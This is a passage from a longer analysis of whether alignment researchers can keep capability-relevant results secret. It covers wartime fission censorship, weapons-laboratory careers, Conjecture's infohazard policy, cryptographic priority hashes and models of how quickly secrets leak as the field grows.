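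In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart describes what Szilard and his friends proposed to other laboratories that March. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to certify who had found what first, but the journals would not print them until everyone was sure they were harmless. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would see the manuscripts.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the agreement, partly out of worry about priority. They doubted everyone would keep to it, and thought they might struggle to raise money for nuclear power if someone else published first. A mistaken news release had also suggested that Americans had beaten them to an important result. The French went on publishing, and the scheme collapsed.

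American physicists revived this practice in 1940. Szilard sent the journal *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor and asked it to delay printing. Szilard (1940) explained in his covering letter that the government had shown some interest in the subject for reasons of national defence. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis already in proof.

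Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these favours into a system. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's account of the bomb project, Breit had proposed a censorship committee that April. By the summer, journal editors had agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee mailed them out for comment, released the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

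Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted two papers on the discovery of plutonium to *Physical Review* in January and March 1941. The journal printed them in April 1946 (*How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published*, APS News, 2024). They were on a list of 18 withheld papers whose authors had all told the editor they favoured publication. Seaborg and Edwin McMillan shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1951.

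The deposit preserved a record of who had found what, but Seaborg hardly needed it. The government had described plutonium to the world in August 1945, and the people who mattered knew who had discovered it. A scientist with a less famous result might have gained much less from a paper that came out five years late. The end of the war also gave the editor an obvious time to release everything. An alignment researcher who withholds a method because it might speed up AI has no such obvious time to publish.

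### Publishing a hash of the manuscript

A researcher today can get a dated receipt for a manuscript without showing it to an editor. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files with the same string.

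The procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher finishes the manuscript, adds the contributors' names and a long random number, and saves a copy that nobody will alter.
2. They run the hash function on that copy.
3. They post the resulting string in several public places that record the date.
4. When the result is safe to release, they publish the file. Any reader can run the same function and check that the strings match.

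The random number stops people from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only a short statement such as "method A works", a rival could hash that statement and a few hundred alternatives and see which one matched the file's hash.

The idea is much older than computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and he gave the solution two years later.

A matching hash proves that somebody had this exact file by the date the hash was posted. It doesn't prove who wrote the file, since a thief could hash a stolen manuscript, or that the result is true or important. Someone could also hash ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. An institute can prevent this by keeping a numbered public list of its hashes, so that readers can see how many of the files it has never revealed, but rivals can also use the list to see how often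 the institute finds something worth hiding.

A hash of a withheld result doesn't help in a job application, because the employer sees only 64 meaningless characters. Even after the researcher releases the result, people may go on crediting whoever explained the idea to them first, as they did with public-key cryptography after GCHQ produced its dated reports. But making a hash is free and takes a few minutes, so researchers have little reason not to do it.

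### Careers inside the weapons laboratories

Large secret organisations can offer scientists a whole career internally. Staff write classified reports, and managers who can read those reports decide on promotions and prizes. At the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, the ultimate measure of a designer's competence was a nuclear test, according to the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), which Congress set up to study recruitment. Tests followed an intense review by other experts. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson told Caldicott in an interview, *Designed for death*, that laboratory life revolved around designing and testing new weapons until the United States stopped testing in 1992.

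A nuclear test gave managers strong evidence about a weapons designer who had never published in a journal. Once testing stopped, they had to rely on reviewers' judgement alone. The Commission wanted the reviewers to come from both design laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, and to have no direct part in the work. It thought retired designers would be especially valuable.

Alignment researchers are in a similar position to US nuclear weapons designers after explosive testing stopped in 1992, because they can't run the decisive test of their work. They can test a method on today's models, but nobody can yet test whether it keeps a far more capable system under control. An alignment institute that promotes people for secret work therefore has to rely largely on colleagues' opinions.

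The weapons laboratories still managed to hire, though they had to work hard at it. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that from 2000 to 2003 the eight American weapons sites hired on average 69% more workers with critical skills than they lost. Sandia, one of the three laboratories, sent recruiting teams to 22 universities and offered more than 1,200 internships a year. The hiring figures include engineers and technicians as well as scientists, and many of these workers would not have published much anywhere.

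The Commission surveyed essential staff, who considered job security, challenging work and benefits the three most important features of a job. People who cared most about publishing had presumably taken jobs elsewhere or already left.

Weapons scientists found it hard to leave the field. In extracts from Debra Rosenthal's 1990 book *At the Heart of the Bomb*, collected by the Los Alamos Study Group, scientists explain that they could not list classified projects on a public résumé. Some academics refused to send them drafts of papers. One man told Rosenthal, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave." A young designer at Los Alamos complained that people could do very bad technical work there without anyone knowing. This seems to conflict with the Commission's account of intense review, but they could both be right if the reviewers came from the same closed group and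 shared its blind spots.

An internal reputation also lasts only as long as the field in which people recognise it. Gusterson (2005), in *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns*, treats weapons science as a case of "involution", his word for the withering of a field through exhaustion or outside constraints. As the field shrinks, a weapons designer admired only by other designers has fewer admirers each year.

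The system depended on a state that could fund people's entire careers. In 2003 the eight sites had about 10,200 workers with critical skills, so someone bored at one could hope for a job at another where people understood their work. Authors of classified work also had many potential readers. Galison, in *Removing Knowledge*, counts four million Americans with security clearance and estimates that the classified literature is five to ten times the size of the open literature. GCHQ, where Cocks did well, had the same advantages on a smaller scale.

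MIRI had about 20 researchers at its largest. For a group that small, an internal journal would be little more than a shared folder, and a prize judged by the winner's close colleagues would not impress outsiders. Small institutes could perhaps pool their archives and judges, but they would then need rules about who may read what.

### Conjecture's three tiers

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) attempts to set such rules. It covers only information that could speed up the development of powerful AI, not information that would merely embarrass the company. Staff label each project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Private projects are open to particular groups, such as all of Conjecture or another alignment organisation, and public projects are open to anyone.

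Every secret or private project has an access document, which records who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, had access to everything. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to give a good reason if he refused.

Conjecture justified the lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95^30, or 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%. This assumes that people leak independently, but even if they don't, a secret that everybody in the company knows will probably get out.

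Tiers of disclosure can replace some of the criticism and teaching that researchers get from publication, because people on the same access list can talk freely to each other. Conjecture also hoped that organisations with similar rules would trust each other more, though it had little way to enforce those rules beyond the threat to a leaker's reputation.

Conjecture's secrecy rules do much less for a researcher's career than publication does. Members of a secret project could say that they worked on something secret, but nothing more unless everyone on the project had agreed in writing. Conjecture also told staff to share secrets by word of mouth where possible. That makes leaks less likely, but it leaves researchers with fewer dated documents that could later prove what they did. An institute that adopts this rule should still allow one finished write-up of each result, and record a cryptographic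 hash of it.

It is also much easier to make a project secret than to release it. Every member has to agree before a secret project can become private. If each member has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 59% with five members and 35% with ten. A reader pointed out this flaw when Conjecture posted the policy on LessWrong. To make a private project public, members again have to agree unanimously, and then persuade a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

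Another commenter, from the organisation Lightcone, warned that consulting outsiders would turn a decision that takes days into one that takes months. The commenter suggested that the outsiders promise to answer within a month or so, and that Leahy reply the same day when someone asks to share a private project with a particular person. Otherwise, a team might get useful advice months later than it could have.

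Conjecture expected secrecy to strain its employees emotionally as well. Most were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues, often by talking about projects. The company considered, but did not promise, making sure that nobody worked only on secret projects and adding to the list a trusted friend who would know the outline but not the details.

Conjecture planned to review the policy with its staff every quarter. One reader asked for a public update after six months, noting the irony that writing one might leak information. The published policy is a design written before anyone had used it for long, so it isn't evidence that the tiers worked or that many secret projects ever became public.

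### Experts who read the work and vouch for it

Under confidential review, an institute asks a few outside experts to sign a confidentiality agreement, read withheld work and question its author. The author gets criticism during the project, and the experts can later write references that assess the quality of the work without revealing its content.

Several people have tried or suggested something close to having outsiders assess researchers by their unpublished work. Breit's committee gave authors expert readers, and Larks wondered whether major donors could read MIRI's secret research and endorse it. Conjecture listed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as outsiders it might consult, but only about whether to release work, not about how good the author was.

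A reference is worth little if the reviewer praises everybody. In the earlier hiring example, an applicant from an institute with a known publication ban starts with a 50% chance of being strong. If a strict reviewer praises 80% of strong researchers and 30% of the others, praise raises the chance to 73%, just as passing the work test did. If a generous reviewer praises 95% of strong researchers and 80% of the others, praise raises it only to 54%.

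Reviewers in a small field may well be too generous, because the author may be a friend or because they may want a favourable review in return next year. They could make their reviews more informative by ranking the work against other projects they have read and stating how many they have read. An employer learns much more from "better than eight of the ten I have reviewed" than from "excellent".

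Each reviewer is also another person who might leak. By Conjecture's method, a team of four whose members are each 95% reliable has a 19% chance of a leak, and adding three equally reliable reviewers raises that to 30%. If everyone is 99% reliable, the chance rises only from 4% to 7%, so it matters a lot whom the institute picks.

Good reviewers will be hard to find. The weapons laboratories could call on retired designers who had nothing to gain, but alignment is too young to have many retired researchers, and its senior people already have too little time to supervise juniors. An institute should expect to wait, and to pay for several days of a reviewer's time.

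### Keeping some work public

A researcher who spends part of their time on publishable work has a public record that strangers can judge without taking anyone's word for it. Hubinger's exception at MIRI allowed nearly all his work to be public, and an institute could offer every newcomer a smaller exception that covers part of their work.

The weapons laboratories give newcomers open work largely by accident. According to GAO, security clearances took one to two years, and most sites put new staff on unclassified but cutting-edge projects in the meantime. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 9* reports that Frank Klotz, who then ran the agency responsible for the weapons sites, told a Senate subcommittee that a programme of basic and exploratory research let new graduates start work while they waited. In 2015 the Energy Department's contractor-run laboratories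 spent $542 million on the programme, about 4.2% of their operating budgets, according to Exchange Monitor.

An alignment researcher would need a larger share. Suppose a modest paper takes six months of full-time work. One day a week for three years is a little over seven months, enough for one paper, and two days a week is enough for two. At a salary of $150,000, one day a week costs the institute $30,000 a year, half the $60,000 premium in the earlier recruitment example. It probably also helps a young researcher's next job application more than the premium would.

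The day set aside for public work tends to disappear when the secret project gets busy, because managers care more about the project they hired the researcher for. It is safer to do the public work first, as recruits at the weapons laboratories do while they wait for clearance, and to start on the secret project once a draft is finished.

Choosing a topic for the public paper is awkward. If it is close to the secret project, the researcher may not be able to tell which ideas are safe to use, as happened to Kwa's team with Soares's ideas. A distant topic avoids this problem, but readers learn less about the work the researcher knows best. The worst choice is a topic where nobody can predict how dangerous the results will be, because the institute may withhold the public paper too.

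### Money

Weart quotes Szilard's 1940 advice to the government's uranium committee that physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves should not have to give up publishing without compensation. Szilard suggested adding to their university salaries, perhaps from a special fund. The committee did almost nothing about secrecy and left the physicists to censor themselves.

Higher pay compensates researchers for not publishing, but it doesn't replace any of the functions of a published paper. It also comes while they are employed, when they feel the loss less than they will when looking for their next job. An institute could instead guarantee a year's salary to anyone who leaves with most of their work still withheld, so that they have time to produce work they can publish.

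The guarantee could cost less than paying everyone a premium. In a team of ten earning $150,000 each, if two people leave every year, the guarantee costs $300,000 a year, while paying everyone an extra $60,000 costs $600,000. The guarantee also makes leaving easier for people who would otherwise stay because they have no publications.

An institute may run out of money just when everyone leaves, so the promise is only worth much if a separate funder holds the money or it sits in an account the institute can't draw on. Even a government can't guarantee a job for life. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise found that the weapons sites had cut about 23% of their workforce since 1993, and that many of the remaining workers were anxious about their jobs.

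### A junior researcher on a three-year secret project

A small alignment non-profit might offer $150,000 a year to a researcher with a new degree and one published paper. The researcher would join a three-year, four-person project, and the non-profit might never release the results. Before the researcher accepts, the non-profit should put the following in writing.

| Promise | What the researcher gains | What they still lose |
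|---|---|---|
| Wording for their CV that gives the general topic, dates and their role | An explanation for the gap | The description doesn't show how good they are |
| One day a week for public work on a topic approved in advance | About one paper | A full-time rival could write six |
| A public hash of every major result, with contributors named in the file | Proof of the date, if the result comes out | No credit until then |
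| A yearly decision on release, with written reasons for refusing | A regular chance to publish | The answer may always be no |
| Two outside reviewers, who will write references for five years afterwards | Criticism and a recommendation | Employers who don't know the reviewers may ignore them |
| A year's salary on leaving, held by another funder | Time to build a public record | Three years in which others built theirs |

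They also need a rule for what happens if someone else publishes the same result. If the chance of that is 10% a year, it is 27% over the three years. The institute should normally release its own version at once, because withholding it no longer protects much. If its version goes further than the published one, the institute could release only the overlapping part. The hash will show that the researcher had the result earlier, although most people will probably still cite the paper they saw first.

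Now suppose nobody else publishes, the project ends and everything stays secret. An employer who knows about the ban and hears praise from a strict reviewer should put the chance that the researcher is strong at 73%. If the researcher also has one good public paper, as informative as the visible results in the earlier example, the chance rises to 89%, the same as for a rival who has published and passed a work test. This calculation favors the researcher, though, because it treats one paper as equal to six and leaves out any good references the rival may have.

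The references matter even more if the project fails, as MIRI's main private project did. Failed projects seldom lead to good papers, but a reviewer who has watched the work for three years can say that the researcher designed careful experiments and knew when to stop. The institute should ask its reviewers to judge the quality of the work as well as the result.

For this one person, the day a week costs $90,000 over three years, the exit year costs $150,000, and the reviewers cost $18,000 if each spends three days a year on the work at $1,000 a day. The total is $258,000 on top of $450,000 in salary, although the $90,000 is working time, not cash. The CV wording, the hashes and the yearly decision cost almost nothing, so even a very poor institute can offer them. If it can afford only one of the others, it should probably keep the day a week, because a published paper still counts if the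 institute closes or the reviewers lose interest.

Some losses remain even if the institute keeps every promise. Outsiders still can't criticise, cite or teach the withheld results. After three years, the researcher will also be less well known than people who started at the same time. A year's salary gives them time to catch up but doesn't provide professional contacts.

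## Can nondisclosure last as the field grows?

A team of five can probably keep a result secret for a few years, and a much larger group can probably delay its release for a few months. Nondisclosure across the whole field is unlikely to last, because each new person who knows a result might release it and each new team working on the same problem might find it independently.

### How many people now work on alignment

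In November 2018 MIRI named four dedicated technical alignment teams: its own, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It added that good researchers also worked elsewhere. MIRI wanted to keep the option of sharing some findings only with other closed safety groups, and it then had very few to choose from.

One researcher estimated that by September 2025 there were about 68 active technical AI safety organisations with the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff, up from about 300 staff in 2022. For the 2025 count, the researcher searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated the staff of each from its website. Staff numbers had grown by roughly 21% a year since 2010, and at that rate would reach nearly 800 by December 2026.

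An increase from four to 68 is 17-fold, but the 2025 list includes professors' research groups and even a few individuals. Thirteen of its entries are dated 2018 or earlier, so growth on a consistent definition is closer to fivefold. The list is also incomplete. A member of the Berkeley centre said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed, and that the count left out Chinese groups and people who do safety work without calling it that.

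Company staff are even harder to count. In March 2026 the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Three of the companies called this too low but declined to give their own figures. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, while the 2025 list gave 40. Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year, estimated in 2025 that more than 500 people worked "in some sense" on just one area, adjusting models' outputs, mostly in company teams. Its review used only public information, so it can't cover undisclosed work.

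The field is still growing fast. Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* cites LinkedIn's October 2026 report that demand for AI safety staff, including policy and product staff, had risen 91% in a year. Fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 technical researchers in 2026, several times the number of people in the 2025 count.

### How quickly a secret gets out

A simple model shows why a result is harder to keep secret when more people know it. Suppose n people or groups know a result, and each has a chance p of releasing it in any year. If they act independently, the chance that it is still secret after t years is (1 − p)^(nt). The table uses p = 2%.

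| Holders | Still secret after 6 months | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 74% | 36% |
| 20 | 82% | 30% | 2% |
| 50 | 60% | 5% | Almost 0% |

For a given p, each holder's yearly chance of releasing a secret, the chance that it stays secret depends only on the number of holders multiplied by the number of years. If p is 2%, that chance falls to 50% after about 34 holder-years, which is nearly seven years for five people but about eight months for fifty. For fifty people to keep a secret as well as five do at 2%, p would have to fall to about 0.2%.

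Independence is a strong assumption, because people who share an employer also share its training, security and mood, so they tend to be careful or careless together. If there is a 50% chance that everyone in a group is perfectly careful, and a 50% chance that each member has a 4% chance of releasing the result each year, the average annual risk per person is still 2%. But the chance that fifty people keep the secret for three years is now 50% instead of 5%. For five people, it rises only from 74% to 77%. The simple model may therefore be much too pessimistic about large groups with good discipline.

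It may also be too optimistic, because p can rise over time. Conjecture expected leaks to become more likely when a secret project runs for a long time, frightens the people on it or excludes their trusted friends. It also thought people could keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. The 2% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for alignment researchers.

If five people know a result, that number doesn't grow with the field unless one of them tells someone or someone else finds it. Secrecy gets harder when a group wants the benefits of sharing, because each team that knows the result could release it. If all four of the teams MIRI named in 2018 had known a result, and each had a 2% yearly chance of releasing it, the result would have had a 78% chance of staying secret for three years. With 68 organisations, the chance would have been about 2%.

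### The most optimistic holder decides for everyone

Even a careful person may leak a result because they sincerely believe it is safe. If several people can each release it alone, the one most optimistic about its safety decides for all of them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose publishing a result would do more harm than good, but each person who knows it has a 15% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. If five people judge separately, the chance that at least one publishes is 56%. With fifty people, at least one will almost certainly publish, even if all of them are equally sensible and well-meaning.

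Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concluded that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They could talk to the others, take a vote or defer to the group. In the example, the chance of a harmful release falls from 56% to about 3% if five people publish only when at least three think publishing is safe.

A vote on whether to publish an idea only works if the people who have the idea know about each other. A researcher with an idea that nobody has published can't tell whether ten others are deliberately holding it back or nobody else has thought of it. If others are holding it back, the researcher has a reason to stay silent, but if nobody else has thought of it, publishing is a chance to get the credit. An ambitious newcomer has the most to gain from believing the idea is new and the fewest contacts to ask.

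Deferring to colleagues can also go too far. In an online debate about sharing rules, one researcher objected to what looked like a duty to keep quiet about anything any colleague considered dangerous. If Alice wants to describe her own research and Bob, who isn't involved in it, is worried, why should Bob decide? Some people worry about nearly everything. If each colleague independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless idea, at least one of 20 will object 64% of the time, and in a field of 600 somebody almost always will.

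The proposer had meant only that the person who shares an idea in confidence decides whether it may go further. The critic admitted the misreading, agreed with the narrower rule, and restated it with a time limit: someone who hears an idea from a person who thinks it dangerous should keep quiet about it until they would have learned it anyway. This rule gives Bob no veto over Alice's work, and people can still publish what they find themselves. But that means it can't stop an independent discoverer who is too optimistic from publishing.

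### When silence only pays if others are silent too

Career rewards make release more tempting, even for someone who agrees the result is dangerous. In this invented example, several researchers hold the same result. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for one of them, counting both their career and their concern for safety.

| Choice | Everyone else withholds | Someone else publishes |
|---|---|---|
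| Withhold | 4 | 0 |
| Publish | 3 | 2 |

If everyone withholds, no harm is done, and this researcher values that more than the credit for publishing. If someone else publishes, the harm happens anyway, and a researcher who withheld gets nothing. So with these numbers, withholding is the better choice only if the chance that all the others withhold is more than two in three.

The level of trust that sustains nondisclosure in a small group can be too low in a slightly larger one. Suppose the researcher thinks each of the others has a 90% chance of withholding. With three others, the chance that all of them withhold is 73%, so withholding is worthwhile. With four others, it is 66%, just below the threshold of two in three, so the researcher should publish. In a group of fifty, withholding would be worthwhile only if the researcher thought each of the others was more than 99% likely to withhold.

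Suppose the researcher is looking for a job, and a publication is worth one point more to them in either case. Publishing alone is then worth 4, the same as universal silence, so withholding is never the better choice, even if they are certain that everyone else will keep quiet. Their beliefs about the danger have not changed. A field that trains thousands of newcomers and then hires them based on their publications puts many people in this position.

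Substitutes for credit, such as references from confidential reviewers, make the agreement easier to keep. If they are worth one point to a researcher who withholds, withholding is worthwhile with only a one-in-three chance that everyone else stays silent. If researchers have 90% trust in each other, the agreement can then hold in a group of up to eleven instead of four. The size of the effect depends on the invented payoffs, but any reward for withholding helps.

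### Enforcement by reputation

In 2022, Conjecture wrote that trust between organisations with secrecy policies relied mostly on the threat that anyone who leaked would ruin their reputation for good. Conjecture thought this was enough "at current scale" because alignment was a small field. Within the company, it also used non-disclosure agreements and dismissal.

That threat works only if people notice the leak, trace it to the right person, and tell future employers and collaborators who care. This is plausible in a field of a few dozen people who meet at the same events, but becomes less so as the field grows. A leak is harder to trace when fifty people had access to the work than when five did. Independent rediscovery also makes guilt harder to establish, because another laboratory might have produced a similar paper without the leak.

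A researcher who loses the trust of one group can now find work with another. Segye Ilbo reports that an alignment post at Anthropic was advertised at $350,000 to $500,000 a year. A company that can pay that much might be wary of someone who leaks, but it might also see breaking a non-profit's safety norm as less serious than revealing a trade secret. Newcomers have less reputation to lose, and many took no part in the conversations that produced the norm. In December 2026, Rodriguez called for far more people to switch careers to AI safety in *It's still up to us in 2027*, so the share of newcomers may well keep rising.

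Reputational damage is also a crude punishment when the facts are in dispute. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 deny leaking anything, and outsiders can't tell whether they did. Some people in the field will hold the dismissals against the researchers, and others will hold them against OpenAI. Someone considering a leak has less to fear from an accusation if they expect this split, but an innocent person who is accused will still lose some colleagues' trust.

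Reputation still matters a great deal within a specialty, where people ask each other for references. Reputation can probably hold together a few teams whose members know each other. Conjecture's wording was suitably modest. The number of technical researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and the 2025 count.

### AI makes secrets expire sooner

Even if nobody leaks a result, it stops being secret when somebody else discovers it. MIRI acknowledged in 2018 that this becomes more likely the longer a release is delayed. AI systems that do research will make such rediscoveries happen sooner.

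The five people have a 74% chance of keeping a result secret for three years, but others may find it independently. Suppose ten outside groups are working on the same problem, and each has a 1% chance a year of finding and publishing the result. The chance that none of them does so in three years is also 74%, so the overall chance that the result stays secret is only 55%. If AI lets each outside group do five years' work in one, that chance falls to 16%, even though the five people are no more likely to leak the result.

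A dispute in mathematics shows how short the interval can be. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether they can break down by producing infinite speeds was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had worked on related equations in their own time for about a year. On 15 August 2026 they obtained proofs of a breakdown, or "blowup", for two simpler systems under a smooth outside force, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026). A computer check confirmed the proofs a week later. Buckmaster thought the AI-written text was dreadful and wanted to rewrite it before publishing.

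Rumours spread that Anthropic had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later realised was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It ran about 10,000 AI agents at a cost of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). After 88 hours, and three weeks after the pair's own breakthrough, the agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations themselves can blow up under a smooth force.

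Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI had used the same unusual approach. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that he credited the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and said almost nobody else he knew was working on it. He and Alpöge had also put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to let him write up the full result, but without Alpöge as a co-author, and that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career by going public.

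Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and said he had followed academic norms, according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. OpenAI said it had not looked up the pair's data to get the result. It said anonymised data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out, The Insider's *Зачем вам разрушать карьеру?* reports. Buckmaster says he had earlier asked the company whether the model could have been trained on that data and got no answer. He says he doesn't know whether his data was used and isn't accusing OpenAI of theft.

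The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that OpenAI's solution closely followed a strategy suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cited. A capable system could have found the same idea in those public papers, so the agents may have worked independently of the pair's proofs, even though OpenAI started because of a rumour about them.

The rumour is the most worrying part for anyone with a secret, because OpenAI decided the problem was worth millions of dollars without seeing a proof. In 2022, Conjecture had already told staff not to reveal even the company's interest in a known technique for training networks faster, because that interest would draw attention to the technique. AI makes such hints more dangerous, since a rival can act on one within days. A team that uses an outside company's AI to draft secret work is also, in effect, sharing the secret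 with that company.

We shouldn't treat the three weeks as typical. The problem was famous, a computer could check the answer, and the pair had proved related results, not the same one. Much alignment research can't be checked by computer. People may need years to evaluate a new way of thinking about an AI system's goals, so an AI search for one would have no signal of success. But a trick for training networks faster is easy to test by training a network. The results that alignment researchers most want to hide because they could also advance capabilities are therefore often the ones that AI can most easily rediscover.

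The dispute also gives researchers a reason to hide unfinished work. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that if OpenAI's conduct became normal, mathematicians could no longer safely discuss a result until they had written it up. A researcher who fears being beaten to a result will tell fewer people about a draft, then publish as soon as possible, whereas a long-term nondisclosure norm requires researchers to keep the work private.

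### Companies do keep secrets

The large AI companies seem to contradict this. They employ thousands of people and compete for the same staff, yet they usually refuse to say how they develop their models or what data they use. If each of the 11,000 employees at the four companies in Glass.ai's count knew the same secret and had a 2% yearly chance of releasing it, there would be a 50% chance of it getting out in just over a day.

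Companies restrict access to secrets, so most employees don't know most of them. They use contracts, the threat of dismissal, and high pay and equity that staff don't want to lose to discourage those who do know them from leaking. These measures work even if nobody agrees that the information is dangerous, and they also work on newcomers, who sign the same contract as everyone else.

Secrecy is also easier for companies, since most commercial secrets only have to last until rivals catch up, and a leak a few months early isn't a disaster.

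Even well-resourced companies have leaks. The report about how OpenAI's Astra model reasoned came out despite the company's rules. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy that October, and that the FBI has since arrested the person. Fear of losing equity or a good reputation in the field would do little to deter a spy. Public leaks are also a poor measure of how often companies keep their secrets, because outsiders never hear about the secrets that survive or those that rivals quietly learn.

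Restricting access is the cheapest of these measures and would cost a small alignment institute almost nothing. In the simple model, cutting the number of people with access from 20 to five raises the chance that a secret lasts three years from 30% to 74%. The institute can also use contracts, though suing a former researcher would be expensive and unpopular. It can't match the pay, so it depends more on its staff continuing to believe in the policy.

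### Which arrangements could survive

| Arrangement | Main threat as the field grows | What it needs to last |
|---|---|---|
| Field-wide norm | One optimist or ambitious newcomer is enough to break it | A narrow scope, a shared way to decide, and enforcement by employers or funders |
| Rule within one organisation | Rediscovery by outsiders | Short access lists, regular review and some reward for staff who withhold |
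| Short embargo | Being beaten to publication | A fixed end date and a use for the delay |

A broad norm across the whole field is the least likely to last, because researchers would have to give up credit on behalf of colleagues they have never met, who may disagree about what is dangerous and may publish first. A narrow norm, such as withholding code or techniques that make training much faster, has a better chance because these are easier to recognise than ideas that might lead to something dangerous in ten years. Researchers would also need somewhere to take doubtful cases, so that neither the most optimistic nor the most anxious person decides alone. Funders could make compliance a condition of their grants, but that wouldn't bind companies that don't need the money.

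A nondisclosure rule within one organisation can survive growth in the rest of the field, because the organisation controls who knows each result and can dismiss people who break the rule. If the organisation keeps telling every employee everything, its own growth is a bigger danger to the rule. It can't stop outsiders from finding the same result, so it should check regularly whether they have and, if so, release its own version.

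Short embargoes hold up best as more people share a secret. In the simple model, fifty people have a 78% chance of keeping a result secret for three months, the same as five people for two and a half years. A short embargo also does much less harm to a researcher's career, since the paper appears in time to help with the next job application. But AI has made even a few months' delay risky for researchers who want to publish first. An embargo that covers several groups should therefore let all of them publish immediately if an outsider publishes the result first.

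An embargo can prevent harm when it gives someone time to fix a problem. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly, by which time the description may do little harm. A model's developer can use an embargo in the same way when an alignment result reveals a weakness in that model. But if the result is a faster way to train any model, there is nothing to fix, and the embargo only postpones the harm. A group that keeps extending the embargo to avoid that harm has adopted indefinite secrecy, and should give its researchers the protection this requires.
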